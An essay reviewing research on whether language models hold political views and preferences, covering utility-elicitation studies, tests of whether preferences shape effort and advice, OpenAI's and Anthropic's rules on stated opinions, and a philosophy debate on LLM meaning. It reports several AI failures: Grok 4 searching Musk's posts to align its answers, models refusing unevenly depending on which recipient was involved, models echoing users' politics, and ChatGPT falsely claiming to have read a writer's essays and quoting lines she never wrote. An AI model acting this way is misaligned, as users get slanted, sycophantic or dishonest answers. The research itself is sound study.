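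A model's average score on a questionnaire may correctly predict its answer to a question without explaining that answer. A left-leaning model may support a carbon tax because of its lean, because the prompt used an environmentalist's vocabulary, or because the arguments for the tax are good. Readers can't tell which from the average score, and the score isn't a reason to reject the answer.

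## Preferences that are consistent in tests but do not guide behaviour

Political questionnaires cover one policy at a time. Researchers can also ask a model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and check whether the choices are consistent with each other. They call this method utility elicitation, because economists call the value someone places on an outcome its utility. Large models' choices are highly consistent, which is the strongest behavioural evidence that models have something like views of their own. The main objection is that these preferences often seem not to affect what a model does outside the test.

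### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events for *Utility Engineering*. In some, "you" receive a kayak or become a fry cook at McDonald's, while in others global poverty falls by 10% or an asteroid devastates the Earth. The researchers showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and sent each prompt ten times. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs likely to be most informative, such as those whose outcomes still had similar estimated values.

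The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool that psychologists have used since the 1920s. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies somewhat each time the question comes up, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

U(x) ~ Normal(μ(x), σ²(x))

The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 0.8 and a kayak 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference is 0.6 and the square root is 1, so the model should choose the horse 73% of the time. If the two variances added up to 4 instead of 1, the share would fall to 62%. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the recorded choices. The means give a ranking, and the variances show how much each outcome's utility fluctuates.

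### Coherence grows with capability

A ranking will fit badly if the choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), as models' comparisons of moral wrongs sometimes did. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the probability was below 1%. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, were more decisive, and the fitted rankings predicted more of their remaining choices.

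A consistent chooser should value a 50% chance of $100 halfway between $100 and nothing, and in the tests, more capable models came closer to doing so. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or put them after long software logs.

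Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that large models make up a new answer each time. But a model can also produce an orderly ranking for somebody else. In the same study, the researchers told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The default ranking could likewise belong to the Assistant persona, or reflect what the model has learned about people's usual preferences. For example, most people would prefer a kayak to a job as a fry cook, although a kayak is of no use to a language model.

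The ranking is also fairly easy to replace. Training a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices by a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The original preferences were therefore not a fixed feature of the system. They could still have been the model's own, since people's values also come from their upbringing and can change.

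### Choosing A in both orders

When models were unsure, they often favoured a letter. On a sample of close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chooses between money and a car:

| Sum of money | Answer with the money as A | Answer with the car as A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B, the car | A, the car |
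| $3,000 | A, the money | A, the car |
| $10,000 | A, the money | B, the money |

If GPT-4o answers "A" all ten times in each order at $3,000, it chooses the money in ten of the twenty trials, and the researchers record a 50-50 preference, which they interpret as indifference. They argue that a model with no preference still has to answer, so it uses a fixed letter as a placeholder. They point out that GPT-4o chose consistently once the sum was clearly higher or lower, and that rankings fitted to the averaged answers predicted other choices better.

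A critic could explain the same table by a habit of favouring the first option. Suppose the car is worth 10 points to GPT-4o, $1,000 is worth 5, $3,000 is worth 9 and $10,000 is worth 14, and GPT-4o adds 2 points to whichever option comes first. The car then beats $1,000 in both orders, and $10,000 beats the car in both orders. At $3,000 the first option always wins, by 12 to 9 if it is the car and by 11 to 10 if it is the money. GPT-4o would then prefer the car to $3,000, but averaging the two orders would hide that preference. The better predictions don't favour either explanation, because averaging can cancel out a habit as well as it can record a tie.

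*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choose by letter mostly when the options are nearly equal in value. This pattern doesn't show whether a model is indifferent or has a constant habit of favouring one letter, because the habit's extra 2 points would also change the choice only when the options are close.

Changing the sum in small steps would be more informative. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it habitually picks the first option, it should keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. A wide range could also mean that it can't compare cars and money precisely, so researchers would need a second test. They could leave out the pairs on which the model always answers "A" and estimate the utilities of the car and the $3,000 from comparisons with other things, such as a holiday. Equal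 estimates would support indifference. If the model reliably chose the car over things that it reliably chose over $3,000, its habit of answering "A" would have hidden a preference for the car.

Researchers can also let the model say that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a retest with the same countries, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that the scores again formed a hierarchy on a scale without a midpoint, but became more uniform when the scale included a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested the stated preferences of 24 models and let them answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended. The models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

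These results suggest that forced choices exaggerate how much models favour one outcome over another. They don't prove that models are indifferent, because someone with firm views can sensibly answer "it depends", and developers may have trained a model to say that all lives are equal whatever its other choices imply. But in tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely shifted the measured preference by more than five percentage points, and that when models did take a side, it was largely the same one as under forced choice. The best evidence would come from giving a model the same pairs in both formats. If it chose the neutral answer mainly on pairs where it had always said "A" under forced choice, that would support Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation.

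### One ranking or several

Averaging may also combine rankings that conflict. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. Given two items from a set, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the American city with more inhabitants, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

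In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, so no single ranking fits all three choices.

Several rankings can produce such a circle even if each is consistent. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time: ABC, BCA or CAB. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed the same result among voters in the eighteenth century.

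Chawla and colleagues' statistical model works in a similar way. It first picks ranking k with probability π(k), then chooses item i over item j with probability

p(i over j) = α/2 + (1 - α) × 1/(1 + exp(θ(j) - θ(i)))

Here θ is an item's score in that ranking, and α is the share of choices made by coin toss. The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which is the exponential of the entropy of the rankings' weights. For example, human answers to the car dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of about 2.6.

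| Who chose | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

On the car dilemmas, a single ranking describes Gemma 4 31B's answers well, as one would expect from a settled view. The ranking favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, much like the most common human ranking. For GPT-OSS 20B, a ranking averaged over all its answers may not match any of the rankings behind its individual replies. Gemma 4's answers about jokes also took about three rankings to describe, so a model can have a settled view on one subject but not on another.

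Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations took about three rankings to describe. Denver, the 19th largest American city, came third in two of them and 41st in the most heavily weighted one. These differences reflect confusion about a fact, and some of the differences among moral rankings may have a similar cause. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models. They also can't distinguish several rankings from random errors correlated across items.

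Chawla and colleagues' test is also weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it appears. It relies on strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues say that all models with a single noisy ranking obey this rule, but that is true only if every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose x has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 8.9, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1. The model then chooses y over z 99% of the time but x over z only 69% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the model has a single ranking of x, y, z.

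A full circle like the one with the athlete is harder to explain away, because in a Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few circles partly because their outcomes differed so much, and it is easier to choose consistently between an asteroid and a kayak than between an athlete and an executive. Chawla and colleagues also predicted held-back pairs better with several rankings than with one, most of all for the car dilemmas and half-lives. But their single rankings treated every item as equally noisy, so some of the improvement may come from the extra flexibility of using several.

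### Writing for a preferred cause

Someone who wants to save giant pandas will usually make an effort when she gets the chance. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes by the preferences of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Most of the outcomes involved saving a number of animals, or a number of people of a certain religion or nationality, and the rest were political policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to fit them.

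Some of those predictions were easy, because saving 1,000 people is obviously better than saving one. But the figure was still 92.1% for policies, which don't involve such numbers. The rankings also contained preferences that developers are unlikely to have intended. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's online account of the study, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from western Europe.

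The models then entered imaginary writing competitions. In one, a model wrote an essay arguing that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If the essay won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. The model also did the same task for an outcome from the bottom third of its ranking instead of the top third. The other tasks were grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared each pair of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

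If the preferences had worked as incentives, the texts written for preferred outcomes should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. The table shows this result along with the control conditions, leaving out ties:

| First text compared with second | First text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Preferred outcome, help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7 to 51.4 |
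| Request for maximum effort, no such request | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer, "a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

When asked for effort, the models wrote reliably better in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they could write better and the judges could tell. The prospect of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any combination. The models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would pay for, because their texts were worse when the outcome was harmful, such as funding for biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups. Zhou and Ackerman had removed refusals, so these were texts the models had agreed to write.

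The researchers also checked whether the preferred outcomes were attractive enough to affect the essays. Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce more wins for the preferred outcome, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help. In the tenth of pairs with the largest differences, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman says that this advantage came entirely from the policy questions and seems to reflect worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for preferred ones. If so, models may respond more to outcomes they reject than to outcomes they favour, but the evidence is weak.

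The result doesn't rule out a small effect, because the interval extends to 53.6% and only 3,865 of the 8,400 comparisons produced a winner. The effort request also made essays about 17 words longer and incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. An incentive that made a model more careful without making its texts longer might have been harder to detect.

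One reader of Ackerman's account objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is reasonable, but a model trained to avoid helping with weapons might react to any mention of them, whether or not it believed the sponsor was real.

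Ackerman concludes that people should assume models lack desires unless other evidence shows otherwise. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, and the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model's ranking of outcomes is a poor guide to how hard it will work for them. A preference can exist without improving someone's work. A doctor may like some patients more than others but treat them all equally well because her job requires it. She might also do better if told to take extra care, so the fact that asking models for more effort worked doesn't show that they lack desires.

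A model's advice to someone who wants to donate to charity is also a more natural place than translation quality to look for an opinion about pandas.

### Preferences in advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five unnamed models to choose between pairs of possible donation recipients, drawn from a list of 72. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings agreed closely with the ones derived from the paired choices, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. As a check, the researchers had the models rank the recipients alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly. This shows that the models could follow ranking instructions, and also that a model can apply an order consistently even if the order does not reflect its preferences.

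In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. Nobody had told the models to follow their own preferences, but their advice matched those preferences almost exactly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This is good evidence that the preferences persist across conversations and affect what users read, but weaker evidence that they guide conduct, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions about the same pairs of names. The models were also told that the user understood the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to give their own preferences.

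Refusals are stronger evidence, because the model isn't choosing between the recipients. Slama and colleagues counted how often they had to repeat a request before a model gave usable donation advice. All five models refused more often when the request involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In three of the models, 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most preferred recipients gave the reason that donating was a personal decision. Only 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least preferred recipients gave that reason, and they often cited a need to stay neutral. A user who saw one refusal could not know that the model would have been less likely to refuse for another recipient.

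The preferences may still not cause the refusals. If a recipient is controversial, a model's safety training could cause both the low ranking and the refusals. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations, not causes, and think their results probably reflect associations learned from training text rather than the pursuit of a goal.

The link mostly disappeared when the models performed tasks. The researchers gave them yes/no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, the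 researchers detected no effect, but they tested only ten recipients and could have missed a small one.

This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs something done. Alternatively, the preferences may be too shallow to affect anything except closely related questions. If the first explanation is right, preferences should influence behaviour more in a model with less helpfulness training, which researchers could test.

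In a longer conversation, the user's views also affect the advice, so a model can state a preference and still recommend something close to what the user already wanted. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot's odds of mentioning its own donation preferences were about three times those of a human adviser, yet participants found the chatbot's advice more in line with their initial opinions.

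Researchers can use games to compare a model's stated preferences with choices that have consequences, at least within the game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes games in which a model's choices affect its own earnings, a partner's earnings and the environment. The researchers used the model's answers to preference questions to predict its choices in the final round, then compared the predictions with its actual choices. The most consistent mismatch was in the model's own earnings. For the partner's earnings and the environment, the result varied by game and model.

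Researchers can also infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how probable each possible situation is and what it would do. They then calculate which weighting of the possible errors would best explain its decisions. If a model recommends surgery, for example, this can help to show whether it assigns the disease a high probability or treats a missed diagnosis as much worse than an unnecessary operation. Asking the model directly about its preferences would not separate these two explanations.

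## What developers tell models to say about their own opinions

Developers also train models in how to talk about their views. In 2023 Anthropic published a list of principles for training its chatbot, Claude. A model used them to compare possible replies, and Claude learned to write more replies like the ones that model chose. One principle was to choose the reply "least likely to imply that you have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude may instead decline to share its view on a contested issue while acknowledging that it has one. Someone who asked Claude for its opinion in both years might have read first that it had none and later that it had one but preferred not to share it. The difference would have reflected a change in Anthropic's rules, whether or not Claude's views had changed.

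OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth since May 2024, according to a Japanese news report that compares it with the August version (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. But the two companies ask for much the same behaviour on stated opinions.

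### Contested political questions

OpenAI wants its models to approach questions objectively by default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it. A user who mentions that she votes conservative and asks about inheritance tax should get the same balanced answer as anyone else, unless she asks for the best case against the tax. The rule targets the behaviour that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured, in which models' answers moved towards users' stated politics.

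Users may not see that a developer has asked the model to take a particular perspective. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model not to follow a developer's instructions without saying so if that would mislead the user, unless the developer had marked the instructions as confidential. A campaign group's chatbot could therefore argue for the group's policies without revealing that it was told to.

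Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer its opinions on the most divisive issues. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust these defaults. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly.

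Many political questions involve both evidence and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs the increase would eliminate, which researchers can study, and partly on how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for other workers. A model could report the evidence on job losses and leave the weighing to the user. But it would still have to describe how clear that evidence is, and a political lean could affect the description.

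OpenAI has changed the wording of its Model Spec more than its approach. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay on the 2024 version, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the original defaults. In announcing the February 2025 version, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, provided that the model didn't promote an agenda. That version had a chapter called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI dropped that title in October 2026, when it reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

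Anthropic has changed its position more, moving within three years from discouraging any sign of opinions to encouraging candour about them, and then to professional reticence. In *Claude's Character*, a post from June 2024, the company rejected training a model to pretend that it had no views. It wanted Claude to be honest about whatever leanings it had after training, even with users who disagreed. Under the 2026 constitution, Claude should still be honest about having a view but is no longer expected to reveal it.

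### Essays, shares and break-ups

Despite this reticence, both companies want the model to tell a student if an essay's argument fails halfway through. In the February 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to give constructive criticism, as a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge" that hands out praise. Anthropic forbids Claude to tell even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as claiming to love a disappointing present.

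OpenAI also asks for consistency in such judgments. In one example from the October 2025 version, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem twice, first as Mike and then as Maria. If Mike's proof gets 5 out of 5 and Maria's gets 4.5, the model has broken the rule. Consistency is easier to check than objectivity, because a tester only needs to change the name and compare the marks.

The rules for personal advice are less clear. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The approved reply declines to give direct financial advice, then says that broad index funds serve most people better than individual stocks and offers to set out the cases for and against Acme. OpenAI rejects an alternative with only a disclaimer and some general considerations. The approved reply is more useful, but a user who took its disclaimer literally might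 not notice that the statement about index funds is a recommendation.

In the same document, when a user asks whether to break up with someone, the approved reply begins, "Only you can decide what's right for you". OpenAI explains the thinking behind such answers more fully in the October 2026 version. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it writes that if a user might later regret sending an angry email, GPT can raise that possibility and help the user think, but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

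Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new examples because many have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The question about the sister whose husband has lost his job is a difficult case. GPT could recommend telling her, set out both sides or leave the decision to the user, and each response could count as helping the user make their own choice.

### Whether the model has opinions at all

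Versions of the Spec from 2025 told the model not to make confident claims about whether it has subjective experience. This rule concerns consciousness and leaves open whether a model has opinions. Anthropic goes further by letting Claude acknowledge a view, though the company remains uncertain whether Claude has any subjective experience.

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence, because the training text, including the constitution, has shaped them. A model's statements about whether it has opinions raise the same problem. A developer can train a model to write "As an AI, I have no opinions", "I think", or "I have a view but would rather not share it", whether or not the model leans one way, so these phrases don't establish whether it has an opinion.

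A developer can use a few examples to change a model's disclaimer about its own opinions, but may find it harder to change which policies the model defends across thousands of differently worded questions. Researchers who want to know whether a model leans politically should therefore give more weight to its other answers than to its description of itself.

### Grok 4's search for Musk's view

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and users soon noticed that it was looking up its owner's opinions. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. By his count, 54 of the 64 sources it cited were about Elon Musk. The programmer Simon Willison asked the same question and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's visible reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". TechCrunch's reporters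 saw similar searches when they asked about immigration and abortion, but not when they asked about the best kind of mango.

Nobody published a count large enough to show how often this happened. Willison reported several cases like his own, and one in which Grok instead looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". People had chosen to post these cases, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok compared the arguments on both sides and didn't search for Musk.

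Willison found nothing in the system prompt that instructed Grok to look up Musk's views. The prompt instructed it to search for sources representing all parties when a question was controversial. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had linked two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. When users asked "What do you think?", the company wrote, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Because it knew that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the system prompt that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If someone asked for its preferences, Grok was to give its own reasoned perspective.

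The explanation fits what users saw, although xAI had an interest in denying that anyone had ordered the searches. If it is right, the thought that an AI has no opinions led Grok to run the searches and then give a one-word verdict on a war instead of staying neutral.

The fix doesn't show that Grok's later views were independent, either. xAI had asked for the phrase "my own analysis", just as other developers ask for disclaimers. Grok might still favour Musk's positions because of its training, in which case users wouldn't see it search for his views. To test this, researchers could turn off the search tool, ask Grok about issues on which Musk disagrees with most other people, and compare its answers with those of other models.

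### How a neutral answer can lean

Suppose someone asks a model whether her city should cap rents. The model replies that it doesn't take sides, then gives three objections to a cap, each supported by a study, and one argument in favour, which it attributes to "activists". The reply never states an opinion, but most readers would come away thinking that rent caps are a bad idea. The disclaimer may even make them less careful, since they have no reason to look for bias in an answer presented as neutral.

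TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, which discusses the February 2025 Spec, argues that ChatGPT's choice of what to include or leave out is an editorial decision even though an algorithm makes it. Refusals can also be slanted. The models Slama and colleagues tested were more likely to refuse donation advice about recipients they ranked low.

### Reticence or candour

Anthropic's main argument for reticence is that Claude talks to so many people. Nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. If ten million people asked a chatbot about a referendum and its opinion changed 1% of their votes, 100,000 votes would move in the same direction. Friends influence votes too, but they disagree with each other, so much of their influence would cancel out.

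Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl worry more about arbitrary stances. They found that ChatGPT took different sides of the trolley problem in different answers. They think chatbots should decline questions that call for a moral stance, because they aren't moral agents, or else present the arguments on both sides. Their objection is strongest against a model that picks sides at random. Such a model does individual readers a disservice but has rather little effect on public opinion as a whole, so the objection from scale is weak in that case. That objection has more force against a model with one firm view, which gives everyone the same answer and could shift an election.

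OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives another reason for reticence: the company doesn't want to be the judge of broad moral questions. Reticence also suits its business. The February 2025 version of the Spec includes protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and in July 2025 an executive order barred "woke" AI from US federal contracts. These interests don't invalidate OpenAI's argument, but outsiders have reason to check whether a model withholds opinions on questions where users need balance or on those that could embarrass its developer.

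Anthropic made the best-known case for candour in its 2024 post. It argued that training gives models leanings whether or not their developers want them, and that a model that claims to have none hides this from its users. If the model admits to a leaning, users can allow for it. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* called OpenAI's habit of presenting both sides "well-intentioned but crude". The commenter would rather train models to distinguish facts from values, so that they don't treat a settled fact as one opinion among several.

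A model that discloses its leanings helps readers only if it describes them accurately. One that called itself a moderate but consistently favoured higher taxes would mislead readers more than one that didn't describe its leanings at all. The evidence on wording also suggests that, on many issues, a model has no single position to disclose.

The case for models withholding their opinions seems stronger on national politics than on personal questions. A chatbot's influence is widest on national politics, and voters can easily find people to argue each side. But someone who asks whether to tell his sister a secret has usually thought of the main considerations already, and a list of them ending with "only you can decide" may not help him. A recommendation with reasons would give him something to disagree with, though he would still need to know that the model might have recommended the opposite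 to someone else.

### How well models follow the rules

Newsroom America reports OpenAI's admission that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI had published a measurement of their political objectivity a year earlier, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The company wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings for each topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then scored the replies for five faults: presenting political views as the responding model's own, amplifying the user's charged language, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason.

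One question was why "we" were paying for "racist border militarization" while children died seeking asylum. OpenAI wanted a reply that covered different views of border policy without adopting the user's framing. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed any sign of bias.

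The second figure could understate how often political replies are biased, because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. If 1% of all replies were political, a rate of 0.01% across all replies would mean that up to 1% of the political ones were biased.

*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* also objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The objection is a little unfair, since the five faults are a working definition, but they do describe how a reply sounds more than whether it is accurate. The first fault matters most here, and a model can avoid it by replacing "I think the border policy is cruel" with "Many people think the border policy is cruel". The new sentence is no longer a stated opinion, but it may affect the reader in nearly the same way. OpenAI's check for one-sided coverage should catch some of these cases, but only if the grading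 model detects what the reply left out.

Anthropic published a different test, *Measuring political bias in Claude*, in November 2025. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay in favour of a Democratic policy and another in favour of the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough, and whether each acknowledged the opposing view.

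| Model | Even-handed across the pair | Acknowledged the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, while GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic's model did the grading, which might have favoured Claude, but two competitors still scored higher than Claude.

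The first column measures fairness between users. A model would get a perfect score if it wrote each user an equally forceful, one-sided essay, even though neither user would see the other side's arguments. One-sided essays are reasonable when people ask for persuasive writing, but this means a model can get a high score while telling everyone what they want to hear. The test also rewards treating both sides equally when the evidence favors one, which Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid.

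Both tests concern politics, where the rules are relatively clear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for areas where the rules are less clear. They gave twelve models from several companies more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and business success. On the requests where the models disagreed most, frequent violations of the Spec by OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as common as usual. The three models judging compliance often disagreed about whether a reply had broken a rule, partly because they interpreted the same passage differently. Some of the violations may therefore reflect unclear rules rather than models failing to follow them. Mowshowitz also complains that the examples in the new version are unclear.

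## Whether a model's "I think" can express an opinion

Suppose a user describes the switch case of the trolley problem to a chatbot and asks what to do, and it replies, "I think you should pull the lever." If a friend said this, her words would be meaningful and would express her view, and she would be accountable if the advice turned out to be careless. Philosophers have questioned whether any of this is true of the chatbot. Some deny that its words mean anything. Others accept that they do, but doubt that the chatbot holds the view they state or that anyone has asserted it. These are separate questions, because a sentence can be meaningful when nobody believes it, and a system could have a view that its sentences don't express.

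### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's reply has no literal meaning. They reason that what a word means on a particular occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models can't have the right intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means, since her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment.

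The reply about the lever contains a similar word, "should", which can express a moral duty or introduce advice on how to avoid prosecution. If the chatbot has no intention, nothing in it determines which meaning applies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a user's question may sometimes supply the missing context. But they extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and they think a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply to it. They compare a model's output to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail only by pretending that somebody wrote it, and they call what she finds there "ersatz meaning".

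Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that even people's words don't depend on intentions in this way. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false, although she never intended to use that word. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

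On Stone and Stojnić's account, a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that selected it has the right causal connection to the word's history. Language models learn words from text written by people who used them with their usual meanings. Training also separates words with the same spelling, because "racket" appears near "tennis" and "serve" in some passages and near "din" and "banging" in others. The model doesn't have to intend to use either word, just as a chess program can make real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

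Slips of the tongue are weaker evidence than they seem, because the person who says "rats" still intends to speak English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that she needs no intention for each word but still insist that she needs some intention to communicate. The chess program is a better reply to them, although its designers did intend it to play chess.

Stone and Stojnić's account also fits the way people criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word" and quoted lines she hadn't written. It is natural to complain that these replies were false, which they could be only if they meant something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the replies were false only within the reader's pretence.

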